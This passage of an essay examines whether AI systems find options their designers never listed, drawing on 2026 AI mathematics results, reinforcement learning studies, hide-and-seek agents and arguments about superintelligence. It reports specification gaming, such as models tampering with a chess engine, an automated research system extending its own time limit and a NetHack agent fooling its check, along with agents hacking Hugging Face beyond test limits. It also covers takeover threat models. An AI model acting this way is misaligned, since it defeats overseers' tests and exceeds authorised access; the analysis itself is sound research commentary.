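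Progress after that was fast. In May 2026 Google announced that AlphaProof Nexus had solved nine open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each and proved 44 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences (Ratnam 2026, *Google DeepMind AI solved 56-year-old math problems*). The same month, an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture from 1946. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. Six per cent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

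Open problems also make good tests, because no answer key can leak into the training data. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes 68 such problems, with a default budget of $300 for each. A system has to submit its solution in formal code. Epoch AI concedes that formalising a solution is a second project on top of finding it, so a system might make a real discovery and still fail because it couldn't formalise it in time.

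### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The problem is whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that an unreleased model produced a proof that they can, in an effort that began only a week earlier. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had been close to their own solution. They alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied.

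A month later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. If each family answered one problem, the success rate would be about 9 per cent. The average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from a single fixed procedure. The exceptions include one of the most striking claims, a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis.

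Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, was more cautious about the procedure. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes his view that people should treat claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems the model had failed to solve. Without them, outsiders cannot tell which kinds of problem the model still fails to solve.

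Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Lean code accompanied about 42 per cent of the main results. Within two days OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. It also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* traces the three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. Fakti credits OpenAI's own audit with finding the error, whereas Infobae credits outside experts. Thezvi notes that the three withdrawn papers had no Lean proofs, and argues that mathematicians eager to find mistakes would have found many more by then if the model's own checking were poor. Sutherland expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but expected some serious errors among those without a formal check.

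A formal check of a proof does not guarantee that the published explanation matches it. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the Lean code published alongside it and found that they do not match. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI suggested that its models may have come up with two different proofs. The prize problem may therefore be solved, even though the proof in the paper is not the one the computer checked.

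### The claims of November

On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found working with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code with no conventional paper. Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it, and all the checkers accepted every step. The hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, so people can read those lines to check that the code proves the right statement.

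By contrast, nobody outside Google had examined the result it claimed the following week. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports on six papers by Cogentic, a system that sends AI agents to explore different routes to a proof while other agents look for errors. The most prominent paper claims a better guarantee for factoring, the task of splitting a whole number into primes. Google said the system had also written a complete Lean version, but the company hadn't yet released the files.

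Mathematicians measure such guarantees with the expression

$$L_N[\alpha, c] = \exp\!\left(c\,(\ln N)^{\alpha}(\ln\ln N)^{1-\alpha}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number to factor and smaller terms are left out. The best proven bound on the expected running time, from 1992, was $L_N[1/2, 1]$. Cogentic's paper claims $L_N[1/3, 105]$. The lower exponent wins eventually, but the constant of 105 delays it a great deal. Setting the two expressions equal shows that the new bound becomes the smaller one only for numbers of about 18 trillion digits, whereas a common size of encryption key has 617. Practical methods already run at a speed that fits an exponent of 1/3, and the difficulty was to prove it. The claimed advance is therefore in what people can guarantee, on a question they had already formulated.

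The gap between claimed and checked proofs widened at the end of November. Леви, in *Математика с ИИ ускорилась*, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI both claimed on 23 November to have solved a 47-year-old problem of the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, and that Anthropic admitted no mathematician had checked its proof. He cites one count in which the Lean community had confirmed only one of at least 12 claimed proofs by 30 November. He adds that another Anthropic researcher cut the Riemann code to 300,000 lines, and that mathematicians had begun a joint project on Terence Tao's blog to turn it into a readable text.

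### Known tools or new concepts

A proof can be correct without being original. Proofs may apply a standard tool that nobody had tried on the problem, combine tools from distant fields, or introduce a new idea. The best evidence so far of an AI introducing a new idea comes from OpenAI's model, which in May disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős arranged the points on a grid so that the number of such pairs grows slightly faster than $n$, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The model found a family of arrangements in which the number grows at least as fast as $n^{1+\delta}$ for some fixed $\delta > 0$.

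In *The Month AI Conquered Math*, Alberto (2026) collects the reactions of leading mathematicians, who called the result an outstanding achievement and credited the system with original and ingenious ideas. Other researchers' reuse of the core technique is stronger evidence than this praise. Within a week, they had adapted it to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026). A construction that worked only by luck for this one problem would have been much harder to reuse.

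The result passes both of Hughes and colleagues' tests for open-ended output, since it surprised experts and they could learn from it. It does not show that the model created a new concept. Erdős had already posed the question in terms of points and distances, and a technique can be new even if every definition in it is old. In Boden's terms, the result is exploratory and perhaps combinational, like move 37, although no list of moves guided the search.

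Aletheia provides a clearer example of combination. Its contribution to a paper in arithmetic geometry used methods from a subfield that the project's human authors did not know. A program trained on most of the literature can combine tools even when few people have learned all of them. This would explain a great deal of success on open problems without any new concepts. Many human mathematicians also make their discoveries this way.

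The Navier–Stokes proof has taught people less so far. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes James Maynard of Oxford, who found it very difficult to extract any understanding from the 166-page manuscript, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown, who thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting. The proof's originality is also disputed. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* summarises the doubt as whether such systems think creatively or only complete the last steps using ideas borrowed from mathematicians. Because people were so close to a solution, this result is poor evidence for or against AI inventiveness.

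The Riemann hypothesis should be a better test. Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If that expectation is right, the 17 million lines of code contain at least one of these. But a sufficiently long argument from known tools could also reach the result, and nobody had yet read enough of them to tell. Omni's *AI-chefen* reports that Maynard called the proof a historic milestone, while Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal complained that Alpöge's four-page explanation was messy.

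Peter Woit of Columbia University argues that the number of solved problems is the wrong measure. In *Slopocalypse*, he writes that mathematicians reward each other for solving famous problems because solutions usually bring new understanding, and that OpenAI exploited this convention by collecting the solutions without the understanding. His complaint points to a limit of proof checkers, which score only correctness and leave mathematicians to judge whether a result was worth having.

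Asking good questions is another part of originality, and Hassabis considers it the hardest part of science. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in the October manuscripts, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suspected the model had generated the questions itself. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked.

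### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

Companies train language models for mathematics partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic checker grades the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Dharna and colleagues argue that this kind of learning can produce new knowledge in games.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) challenge the idea that reinforcement learning teaches language models to solve problems they couldn't solve before. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each up to hundreds of attempts at a problem. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models solved more problems when given many. The researchers conclude that the training made the models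 more likely to choose solutions they could already produce and narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves an easy problem 30 per cent of the time and a hard one 1 per cent of the time. Training raises its success rate on the easy problem to 90 per cent but lowers its rate on the hard problem to zero, because the model now always uses a method that works only on the easy one.

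| | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is three times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model solves nearly every problem if it can try repeatedly and somebody can pick out the correct attempts. Zahavy and colleagues found something similar in chess, where ten varied players together solved more puzzles than one strong player.

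A difference in exploration could plausibly explain the narrowing. AlphaZero's tree search tries moves that the policy network rates as unlikely, and training then teaches the network to imitate the search. Reinforcement learning for language models often uses only the model's own attempts, so it cannot reward a solution that the model never produces.

But a high score after many attempts may come from guessing. Answers in one American contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64 per cent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' reasoning to rule this out, and also tested programming tasks, where guessing rarely works. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted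 an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By that measure, training did improve results even with many attempts.

Other researchers report solutions that the base model never found. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some tasks that the base model failed however often it tried. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan and colleagues taught a model some simple operations on text and then rewarded it for applying two in a row. It learned to chain more than two, which it had never practised. On this account, reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine skills it already has.

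No finite number of failed attempts can prove that a solution was out of a model's reach. A language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so in principle a base model can already write any proof, though the probability may be far too small to matter in practice. Suppose a proof takes 10,000 steps and a base model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. It would complete the whole proof about twice in $10^{44}$ attempts. If training raises the figure to 99.99 per cent per step, the model succeeds more than a third of the time. Every step was already likely before training, so in one sense the model learned nothing new, but it can now routinely find a proof that it would almost never have found before.

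The same issue arose with AlphaZero, which could play any legal move from the start. Training changed which moves it could find with limited computation. Yue and colleagues are probably right about many of the models they tested, which were trained briefly on problems with short answers. We can infer little from their finding about proofs that run to hundreds of pages.

The 2026 results show that language models can produce correct arguments nobody had written before, which counts against any claim that such systems only repeat their training data. The dispute remains unresolved because the results do not show how much reinforcement learning contributed. OpenAI had not released the model behind its October results, so outside researchers could not compare it with its base model, even on a problem with a verified proof.

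### Programs that invent games

In all these cases people supplied the rules, whether of chess or of Lean. Cameron Browne's program Ludi, which he and Frédéric Maire describe in *Evolutionary Game Design* (2010), instead created rules for new games by combining those of existing board games and changing them at random. It then played each new game against itself.

Ludi measured 57 properties of this play, such as how long the games lasted, how often the lead changed and how uncertain the result remained. Browne chose the properties, then asked people to compare known games and weighted each property by how well it predicted their preferences. The program generated 1,389 games and selected 19 as worth playing.

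The best known of these games is Yavalath. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagons. A player wins by making four in a row but loses by making three in a row first. A player can therefore threaten to make four where the opponent's only block would complete a losing three. Together, the two rules produce a kind of forced sequence that is not obvious from either rule alone. A publisher began selling Yavalath as a board game in 2009, and people still play it.

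Later systems use language models to propose rules. For *GAVEL*, Todd, Padula and colleagues (2024) trained a model on descriptions of a large collection of board games, written in a language that grew out of Browne's work. The system removes part of a game's rules, and the model writes a new replacement. Programs then play the resulting game, and the system scores it for balance, how often a player has a real choice, and whether a stronger player beats a weaker one. It keeps good games of many different kinds, so that the collection it builds isn't dominated by one successful formula. Some of the games combine rules in ways not found in the original collection, and the researchers judged several of them promising.

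*Mortar*, by Nasir and colleagues (2026), applies a similar idea to the mechanics of video games, meaning the actions a player can take and their effects. A language model writes each mechanic as code, and the system builds complete games around it. The system scores a mechanic by how much it helps stronger players finish reliably ahead of weaker ones.

These programs expand the list of options, at least for people who play the resulting games, although the programs can only choose rules that can be expressed in description languages designed by people. They are weaker at judging quality. People chose every criterion, and a game can be balanced, decisive and responsive to skill but still become dull after a week. A contest between a strong and a weak program also reveals only the depth that the strong program can find.

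Yavalath is good for a new board game, but Hassabis's test requires a game as deep as Go. Yavalath is less than 20 years old and has had few players, so people can't yet say how deep it is.

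## Agents that found options their designers had not listed

Ludi and its successors wrote rules in languages that people had designed for the purpose. Designers of simulated physical worlds specify much less. They give an agent a few basic actions, such as pushing and grabbing, but don't list what it can achieve by combining them. Agents in such worlds have done things their designers had never thought of as options.

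### Hide-and-seek with boxes and ramps

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of one to three agents each played hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The arena contained walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes, and the layout changed between games. Each game lasted 240 steps. The seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

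At every step an agent could push itself in some direction and turn, grab the nearest object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. After the preparation time, each step brought the hiders a reward of

$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if no seeker sees any hider} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the seekers received $-r$. Agents also lost 10 points for straying too far outside the arena. They earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

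The agents learned by self-play, and their strategies appeared in this order:

| Stage | New strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| 2 | Hiders push boxes together or against walls, lock them and shelter inside | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers move a ramp to the shelter, climb it and jump in | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | About 110 million |
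| 5 | Seekers use a locked ramp to get onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build | About 458 million |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the end, because the hiders seemed to have taken away the seekers' only tool. But the seekers could still climb a locked ramp, and they learned to bring a box to it, climb up and step across onto the box. From there, a seeker could grab the box and push itself forward. The simulator applied that push even when the seeker wasn't touching the ground, and the grab tied the box to the seeker, so the two slid across the arena together. The researchers called this box surfing. In its announcement, OpenAI said it had not known that the environment supported some of the strategies.

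Box surfing used only pushing and grabbing, which the designers had listed from the start. They had not listed "ride a box", because that phrase describes the combined result of many basic actions. In this respect surfing is more like move 37 than it seems. The rules of Go list points on the board and don't mention a shoulder hit, which is the players' name for a plan.

The two cases differ in what people knew about the consequences of an action. Any Go player can say what position follows from placing a stone, but the OpenAI team did not know that the physics of the environment it had built allowed an agent to ride a box. This made no difference to the agents, because the simulator computed the exact result each time they tried it, and the score showed whether it had helped.

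Surfing also depended on a flaw in the simulator. A person standing on a real box can't slide it across a floor by grabbing it and pushing against nothing, so the seekers had discovered very little about how real boxes behave.

In a variant of the game, the agents surprised the researchers without exploiting such a flaw. Three hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from two seekers, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time, when the seekers could not move, to push them into a corner and wall them in with boxes. When the researchers penalised hiders throughout the game for going near the walls, the hiders used a long box to push the seekers into the corner from further away. Baker and colleagues call the strategy "completely surprising", but a child playing against opponents who had to stand still might well have thought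 of it.

### How far the agents' skills reached

Competition explains much of this progress. Each successful strategy defeated the other team's current one, so both teams had to keep finding new ones. The researchers also trained agents without opponents, rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar situations. Those agents moved objects around with little apparent purpose.

The number of stages also depended on the researchers' choices. All six appeared when the walls and starting positions varied between games. Without the walls, training reached only two to four stages, depending on what else varied. The search was also slow. The seekers took about 270 million games to counter the hiders' defence against ramps.

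Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that he found it hard to imagine a Go agent going beyond its game to solve real tasks. He thought hide-and-seek was different because its agents had found their own tools. The team's tests give this view only weak support. The team retrained the hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks with the same actions and kinds of object. On three of the tasks, they did slightly better than agents that started from random settings.

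In another task, building a shelter around a cylinder, the hide-and-seek agents learned slightly more slowly than the beginners, even though they had played hundreds of millions of games around shelters. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skill was too entangled with the rest of what the agents had learned. Halina found the same lack of generality in AlphaGo. The computer scientist Marc Toussaint asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work fits agents to one niche or enables them to handle a new situation on the spot. These results suggest that it fits them to one niche. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that the current game probably has no seventh stage.

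### A radio nobody asked for

Hide-and-seek is one of 26 accounts in *AI Finds A Way*, which also includes Silver's recollection of move 37. Dharna and colleagues gathered 16 new first-hand accounts and took the rest from interviews and publications. They mostly left out tests staged to see whether a system would misbehave.

In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which works by random variation and selection, to set the switches on a circuit board. They wanted the circuit to work as an oscillator, producing a regular electrical signal at 25,000 cycles a second. To force an unusual solution, they left out the capacitors that normally control the timing.

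One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that it was not producing a steady signal. It was using the board's metal tracks as an antenna and amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The scoring measured only two thousandths of a second at a time, about 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the amplified signal seemed stable enough over that period.

Every switch setting was available from the start, so here too the list of basic options was complete. But unlike in Go and hide-and-seek, no rulebook or simulator contained the consequences, because they depended on what else was in the room. The case shows that search can exploit physical facts that nobody wrote down. Radio receivers are more than a century old, so the idea was not new. The circuit was also useless as an oscillator, and it would presumably have failed in a room without computers.

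### Ten dimensions instead of nine

Mario Krenn's program found experimental designs that physicists wanted. In 2014 Krenn began using it to design experiments with entangled photons, which are particles of light whose properties are linked. The program randomly combined virtual versions of the parts in his laboratory and computed the quantum state that each arrangement would produce. It added useful arrangements to its toolbox as single new parts. This extended the program's options, but only with combinations of parts that Krenn had supplied.

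Krenn gave the program two crystals, each of which could produce a pair of photons with three linked states. He assumed that combining the pairs could give at most $3 \times 3 = 9$ dimensions of entanglement. A week later the program had found a state with 10.

Krenn's calculation assumed that each crystal would produce one pair of photons. In the program's design, all four photons came from either one crystal or the other, with the two possibilities in superposition. Which crystal they came from became an additional property that could be entangled. After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, Krenn realised that the program had rediscovered a technique from an experiment by Leonard Mandel in the early 1990s. Krenn had not known of the technique, and he says nobody had connected it with entanglement before.

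He and his colleagues then generalised the idea by hand. They counted the possible arrangements for one, two, three and four sources and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. In an online encyclopedia of number sequences, they found that graph theorists already knew these numbers. The link let them translate questions about experiments into questions about graphs, and several groups have since observed some of the predicted effects.

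This is the best evidence of valuable novelty among these cases, because other researchers built on the result. It is combinational creativity in Boden's sense, because it applied a known technique to a problem where nobody had used it. The limit of nine was Krenn's belief, not a rule of the program, much as the ban on fifth-line shoulder hits was a belief among Go players. The program had an exact simulator and an automatic test of each result, so it worked in conditions closer to a board game's than the subject suggests.

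### What 26 accounts can establish

Dharna and colleagues argue that learning from rewards can produce new knowledge, and their direct evidence comes from games. One example is Diplodocus, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy without messages. It used Germany mainly as a naval power, which experienced players avoid because fleets can't defend the country. Markus Zijlstra, an expert who played against Diplodocus, found the approach extremely effective and adopted a milder version of its style.

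In another study, agents playing a simple repeated game learned a way to extort cooperation from an opponent. Theorists had described this strategy no more than ten years earlier, and it would have counted as a discovery if the agents had found it first.

The collection contains several clear examples of such systems finding something new, and one is enough to refute the claim that they never can. The radio and the photon experiment came from evolutionary and random search, so they don't show that learning from rewards is especially good at finding new things. They suggest that many kinds of search can produce surprising results if there are enough options to try.

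The collection can't show how often this happens, because nobody counted the experiments without a surprise. The rate would be 2.6 per cent if the 26 accounts came from 1,000 projects, but 0.0026 per cent if they came from a million. Researchers also remember and retell striking results more readily than dull ones, and Dharna and colleagues chose the accounts for being unexpected. But many surprises are never published, because researchers often just fix the fault and rerun the experiment.

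Dharna and colleagues nevertheless call creativity and mischief "the rule and not the exception for AI agents", citing similar tricks found by different methods. A humanoid robot trained by reinforcement learning slid along on its hips, and an evolutionary algorithm had earlier made a six-legged robot flip over and move without using its feet. The resemblance suggests that such tricks are easy to find when the rules permit them. But it doesn't show that they are the norm, because both examples were included in the collection for the same reason.

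### Two ways to beat a chess engine

AlphaZero could output only legal moves, so it could win at chess only by playing it. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues gave language models a computer and told them to beat a strong chess engine. Some of the models altered the game instead of playing it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before acting, often did this without any hint, while other language models did it only after the researchers told them that ordinary play would not work.

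The language models tampered with the game, which AlphaZero never did, but this does not by itself show that they were more inventive. Tampering goes outside the rules of chess, but like bribing a referee, it is an old way to win. The models were also much worse at chess than AlphaZero, so they had more to gain from finding another way to win.

The range of available actions explains part of the difference. A language model that could only choose from a list of legal moves would also have had to play chess, however much it knew about cheating. Dharna and colleagues make a similar point about programs that write code. Code can interact with the computer that tests it, so it can affect the test as well as the task. The AI Scientist, an automated research system, ran into a two-hour limit on its experiments and tried to extend the limit instead of making its code faster.

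Agents don't need human text to use a wide action set in this way. In early experiments with the war game StarCraft II, agents learned to leave the area where they controlled their units. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought the battle for them. These agents learned from rewards alone, like the seekers that rode boxes. If AlphaZero's training had included an action that changed the result directly, and the score had counted such wins, self-play might have found that action too.

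Knowledge from text becomes important when useful actions are rare. Almost any push moves a hide-and-seek agent a little and changes what it can see, so random behaviour soon produces something to learn from. Typing at a computer is different. With 100 possible characters, the number of strings of 20 characters is

$$100^{20} = 10^{40}$$

and hardly any of them do anything. A program that began with random typing would practically never hit on a particular command of that length. A language model can write one at the first attempt, because it has learned from text what commands look like and what they are for.

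An agent for NetHack, a dungeon game, gives a rough idea of what a language model's knowledge adds when the action set stays the same. Researchers trained the agent to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down, and used a language model's sense of what progress looks like to reward it. The agent succeeded 40 per cent of the time, but it did so by staying on the first level and killing and eating a monster that causes hallucinations. While the agent was hallucinating, every monster kept changing its appearance, and once one beside it looked like the Oracle, the automatic check recorded a success.

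Earlier programs had not found this trick. The researchers suspect that the language model's guidance led their agent to explore more deeply and come across rarer features of the game, though they did not isolate that cause. If they are right, human-written text can help an agent find unintended options even when the agent itself produces no text.

All the language models in the chess experiment had access to the computer and had learned from human writing, so neither factor explains the differences between them. Some models tampered with the game only after a hint that ordinary play would fail. The hint doesn't teach a model how to tamper, so these models could evidently already think of tampering, and the hint changed whether they chose it. The gap between them and the reasoning models may therefore reflect how readily a model gives up on the expected approach more than how well it invents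 alternatives.

A fairer test of inventiveness would give several systems the same actions and background knowledge, and count only solutions new to both people and the system. By that standard, Krenn's program did better than the language models that altered a chess game, although it had a much narrower choice of actions.

A system's behaviour is harder to anticipate when it has a wider set of actions to choose from. A learned controller for a fusion reactor stabilised the plasma with magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which strained the machine so much that the physicists asked for it not to happen again. The researchers removed those coils from the controller's action set and retrained it, which was possible because the set was small. An agent with a general-purpose computer and a network connection has too many possible actions to list. METR's *Brief independent investigation of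 agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents went far beyond the intended limits of any test and spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while coordinating on an unsanctioned message board.

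## Arguments for and against reasoning from games to the world

Years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, some writers used the surprises in chess and Go to argue that AI systems would one day act in ways nobody had planned for. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Game programs found good strategies that experts had missed.
2. They did so through a general ability, not one tied to board games.
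3. That ability also works where nobody has listed the options.
4. A sufficiently capable AI would therefore find actions in the world that nobody foresaw.

Someone could reject this reasoning from games and still accept the fourth statement on other grounds. For example, the behavior of computer-using agents is more direct evidence for it than any board game. The dispute here is over how much evidence the games add.

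### Who accepts which premise

Few people deny the first premise for Go. Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his conclusion that after thousands of years of improving their tactics, "humans are completely wrong". Chess gives weaker support, since AlphaZero found no secret shortcut in it. Davidmanheim, in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, suggests that this difference comes from the games themselves. He is unsure whether AlphaGo's move 37 was beyond what Go experts could understand or only a style they could learn by rethinking the game. Professionals later used engine openings, which favours the second possibility.

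The second premise is ambiguous. "General ability" can mean a method that people can apply to many games, or a trained program that can play many games. AlphaZero's method was general in the first sense, and Lyre calls AlphaZero's capabilities potentially generalisable within a large domain of tasks. He also considers AlphaZero a long way from general intelligence, because someone had to specify the target it was trained to reach. The trained programs were not general in the second sense, which is why Halina and Marcus objected. An agent needs the second kind of generality to handle situations its training did not cover.

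The essay *Generalisation isn't actually that important* questions whether an AI would need such broad ability to beat people. Stockfish is rated more than 800 points above the highest human rating, yet people understand some positions better. By analogy, an AI could win a struggle for control of the future without surpassing people in every field. But Stockfish's gaps do it little harm because those positions rarely arise in ordinary games. Positions in which KataGo misjudged rings of stones were just as rare until an opponent deliberately aimed for them.

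Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020) defend the third premise in *Domain-Level Explainability*. They extend the argument from Go to the world by using the example of Dota 2, a team video game in which players see only part of the map. OpenAI's Dota 2 program chose among up to 170,000 possible actions at a time and beat some of the best players, one of whom said that professionals now mostly copy its style. Andrulis and colleagues conclude that people can expect similar surprises in real applications, but concede that nobody can guarantee one for any given problem.

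However, the 170,000 actions in Dota 2 still form a finite list, and the game computes what each action does and determines the winner. The Dota 2 results extend the evidence to hidden information and teamwork but do not test the third premise.

### Cognitive uncontainability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reaches the conclusion from the limits of the people making the predictions. In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), he calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in some domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or predict sharply what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, but the novice can easily contain it in the wider world, knowing that it won't reach out and knock over the board.

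Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play at least as well by making the predicted moves. A weaker player must therefore fail to predict some of them. But that player still knows every legal move and is uncertain only about which one the program will choose. Outside games, people may also not know what all the possible actions are.

In what Yudkowsky calls strong uncontainability, the agent also uses facts that people don't know. Someone in the eleventh century could understand a plan to cool a house by running river water over its surfaces, but would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because it relies on facts about nature that nobody then knew.

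Move 37 resembles the air conditioner in that experts saw it and some still took it for a mistake. But those experts knew every rule that made the move work and lacked only the ability to follow its consequences far enough. Go has no undiscovered laws, so no Go move can show how good a program is at discovering them.

Companion pages on Arbital, the website that published Yudkowsky's article, explain why the world differs from a game board. *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a chess game played in a real room, such as annoying or drugging the opponent, switching pieces unseen, or sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. Its specific claim is that people should assign at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, is uncontainable. The only exceptions are systems with extremely restricted options,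 such as one that only reports whether a mathematical statement is provable.

A novice playing chess against Stockfish can't predict which move will decide the game but can safely predict that Stockfish will win. "We'd Lose", the sixth chapter of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same kind of prediction about a fight between humanity and a superintelligence. Go strengthens the comparison, because even the best players in the world misjudged a move that was already on the board. According to the book's *Resources for Chapter 6*, the chapter also deals with how an AI stuck inside a computer could be a threat.

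However, the novice's prediction rests on a long record of games played under the same rules from equal positions. No such record exists for conflicts between people and machines. Uncontainability also describes what people don't know, not what an agent can do. Yudkowsky himself notes that an agent less competent than a person could still be unpredictable because it searches a part of the search space that people find difficult. He thinks most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit that description.

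The notion is therefore more useful for challenging claims of safety than for forecasting. An engineer who says that a system has no way to cause harm is claiming to know all of its options. A few surprises are enough to undermine that claim, even if most unforeseen actions would fail.

### Physical law as a rulebook

Some people answer the objection that the world lacks a game's rules by pointing to physics. Every action must obey the same laws, so on this view the world is a game on a much larger board. Arbital's page *rich domain* places domains on a single scale, from noughts and crosses, chess and Go as pure logic, through noughts and crosses in a real room, to the human brain, the Internet and the whole world. A comment under *When do brains beat brawn in chess* suggests that in the game of "Real Life", people of ordinary ability are like a four-year-old playing chess for the third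 time.

People also choose among physically possible actions, which weakens the complaint that a machine only picked from the available options. Wiggins's result that changing the rules is a way of exploring possible rules weakens it too.

The reply gives much less reason to think that AlphaZero's success would carry over. AlphaZero needed its options, their consequences and its score in a form it could use. The laws of physics don't specify a score or divide the motion of atoms into options such as "offer the customer a discount", and nobody can use them to calculate how the customer will respond.

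Even with a clear score, trials in the world are slow. If 1,000 companies each tested one business plan a day, they would need about 120 years to run as many trials as the 44 million chess games AlphaZero played in training. A program could instead learn an approximate simulator, as MuZero did for its games. Its success would then depend on the simulator's accuracy. AlphaZero's results aren't evidence of how accurate a learned simulator would be, because AlphaZero had the exact rules.

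Ted Sanders argues for the opposite conclusion in *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, reasoning that the laws of physics that bind people will also bind any AI. It will need energy from the Sun, the Earth or the Moon, and its heat engines can't exceed the same theoretical limit on efficiency. Any power source it builds will probably be one people have at least considered. He expects that an AI asked to design a fusion plant would start from known approaches, run imperfect simulations and decide which experiments to do next.

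One commenter answers that AlphaZero found no "hacks" in chess because chess has none, whereas the physical world does. Living cells contain molecular machinery far beyond what people can build, so the laws of physics permit a great deal that existing technology doesn't achieve. Sanders's standard is also easy to meet. People had considered flying for centuries before anyone built an aeroplane, but that didn't help them foresee how aircraft would change war.

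### Superhuman play without omnipotence

Sanders also uses chess to show how much even a vastly superior player can't do. He puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3,500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 rating points. On those figures, AlphaZero without its queen would play like someone rated about 1,500, and a grandmaster rated 2,500 should crush it. The standard formula gives the grandmaster an expected score of

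$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(1500-2500)/400}} \approx 0.997$$

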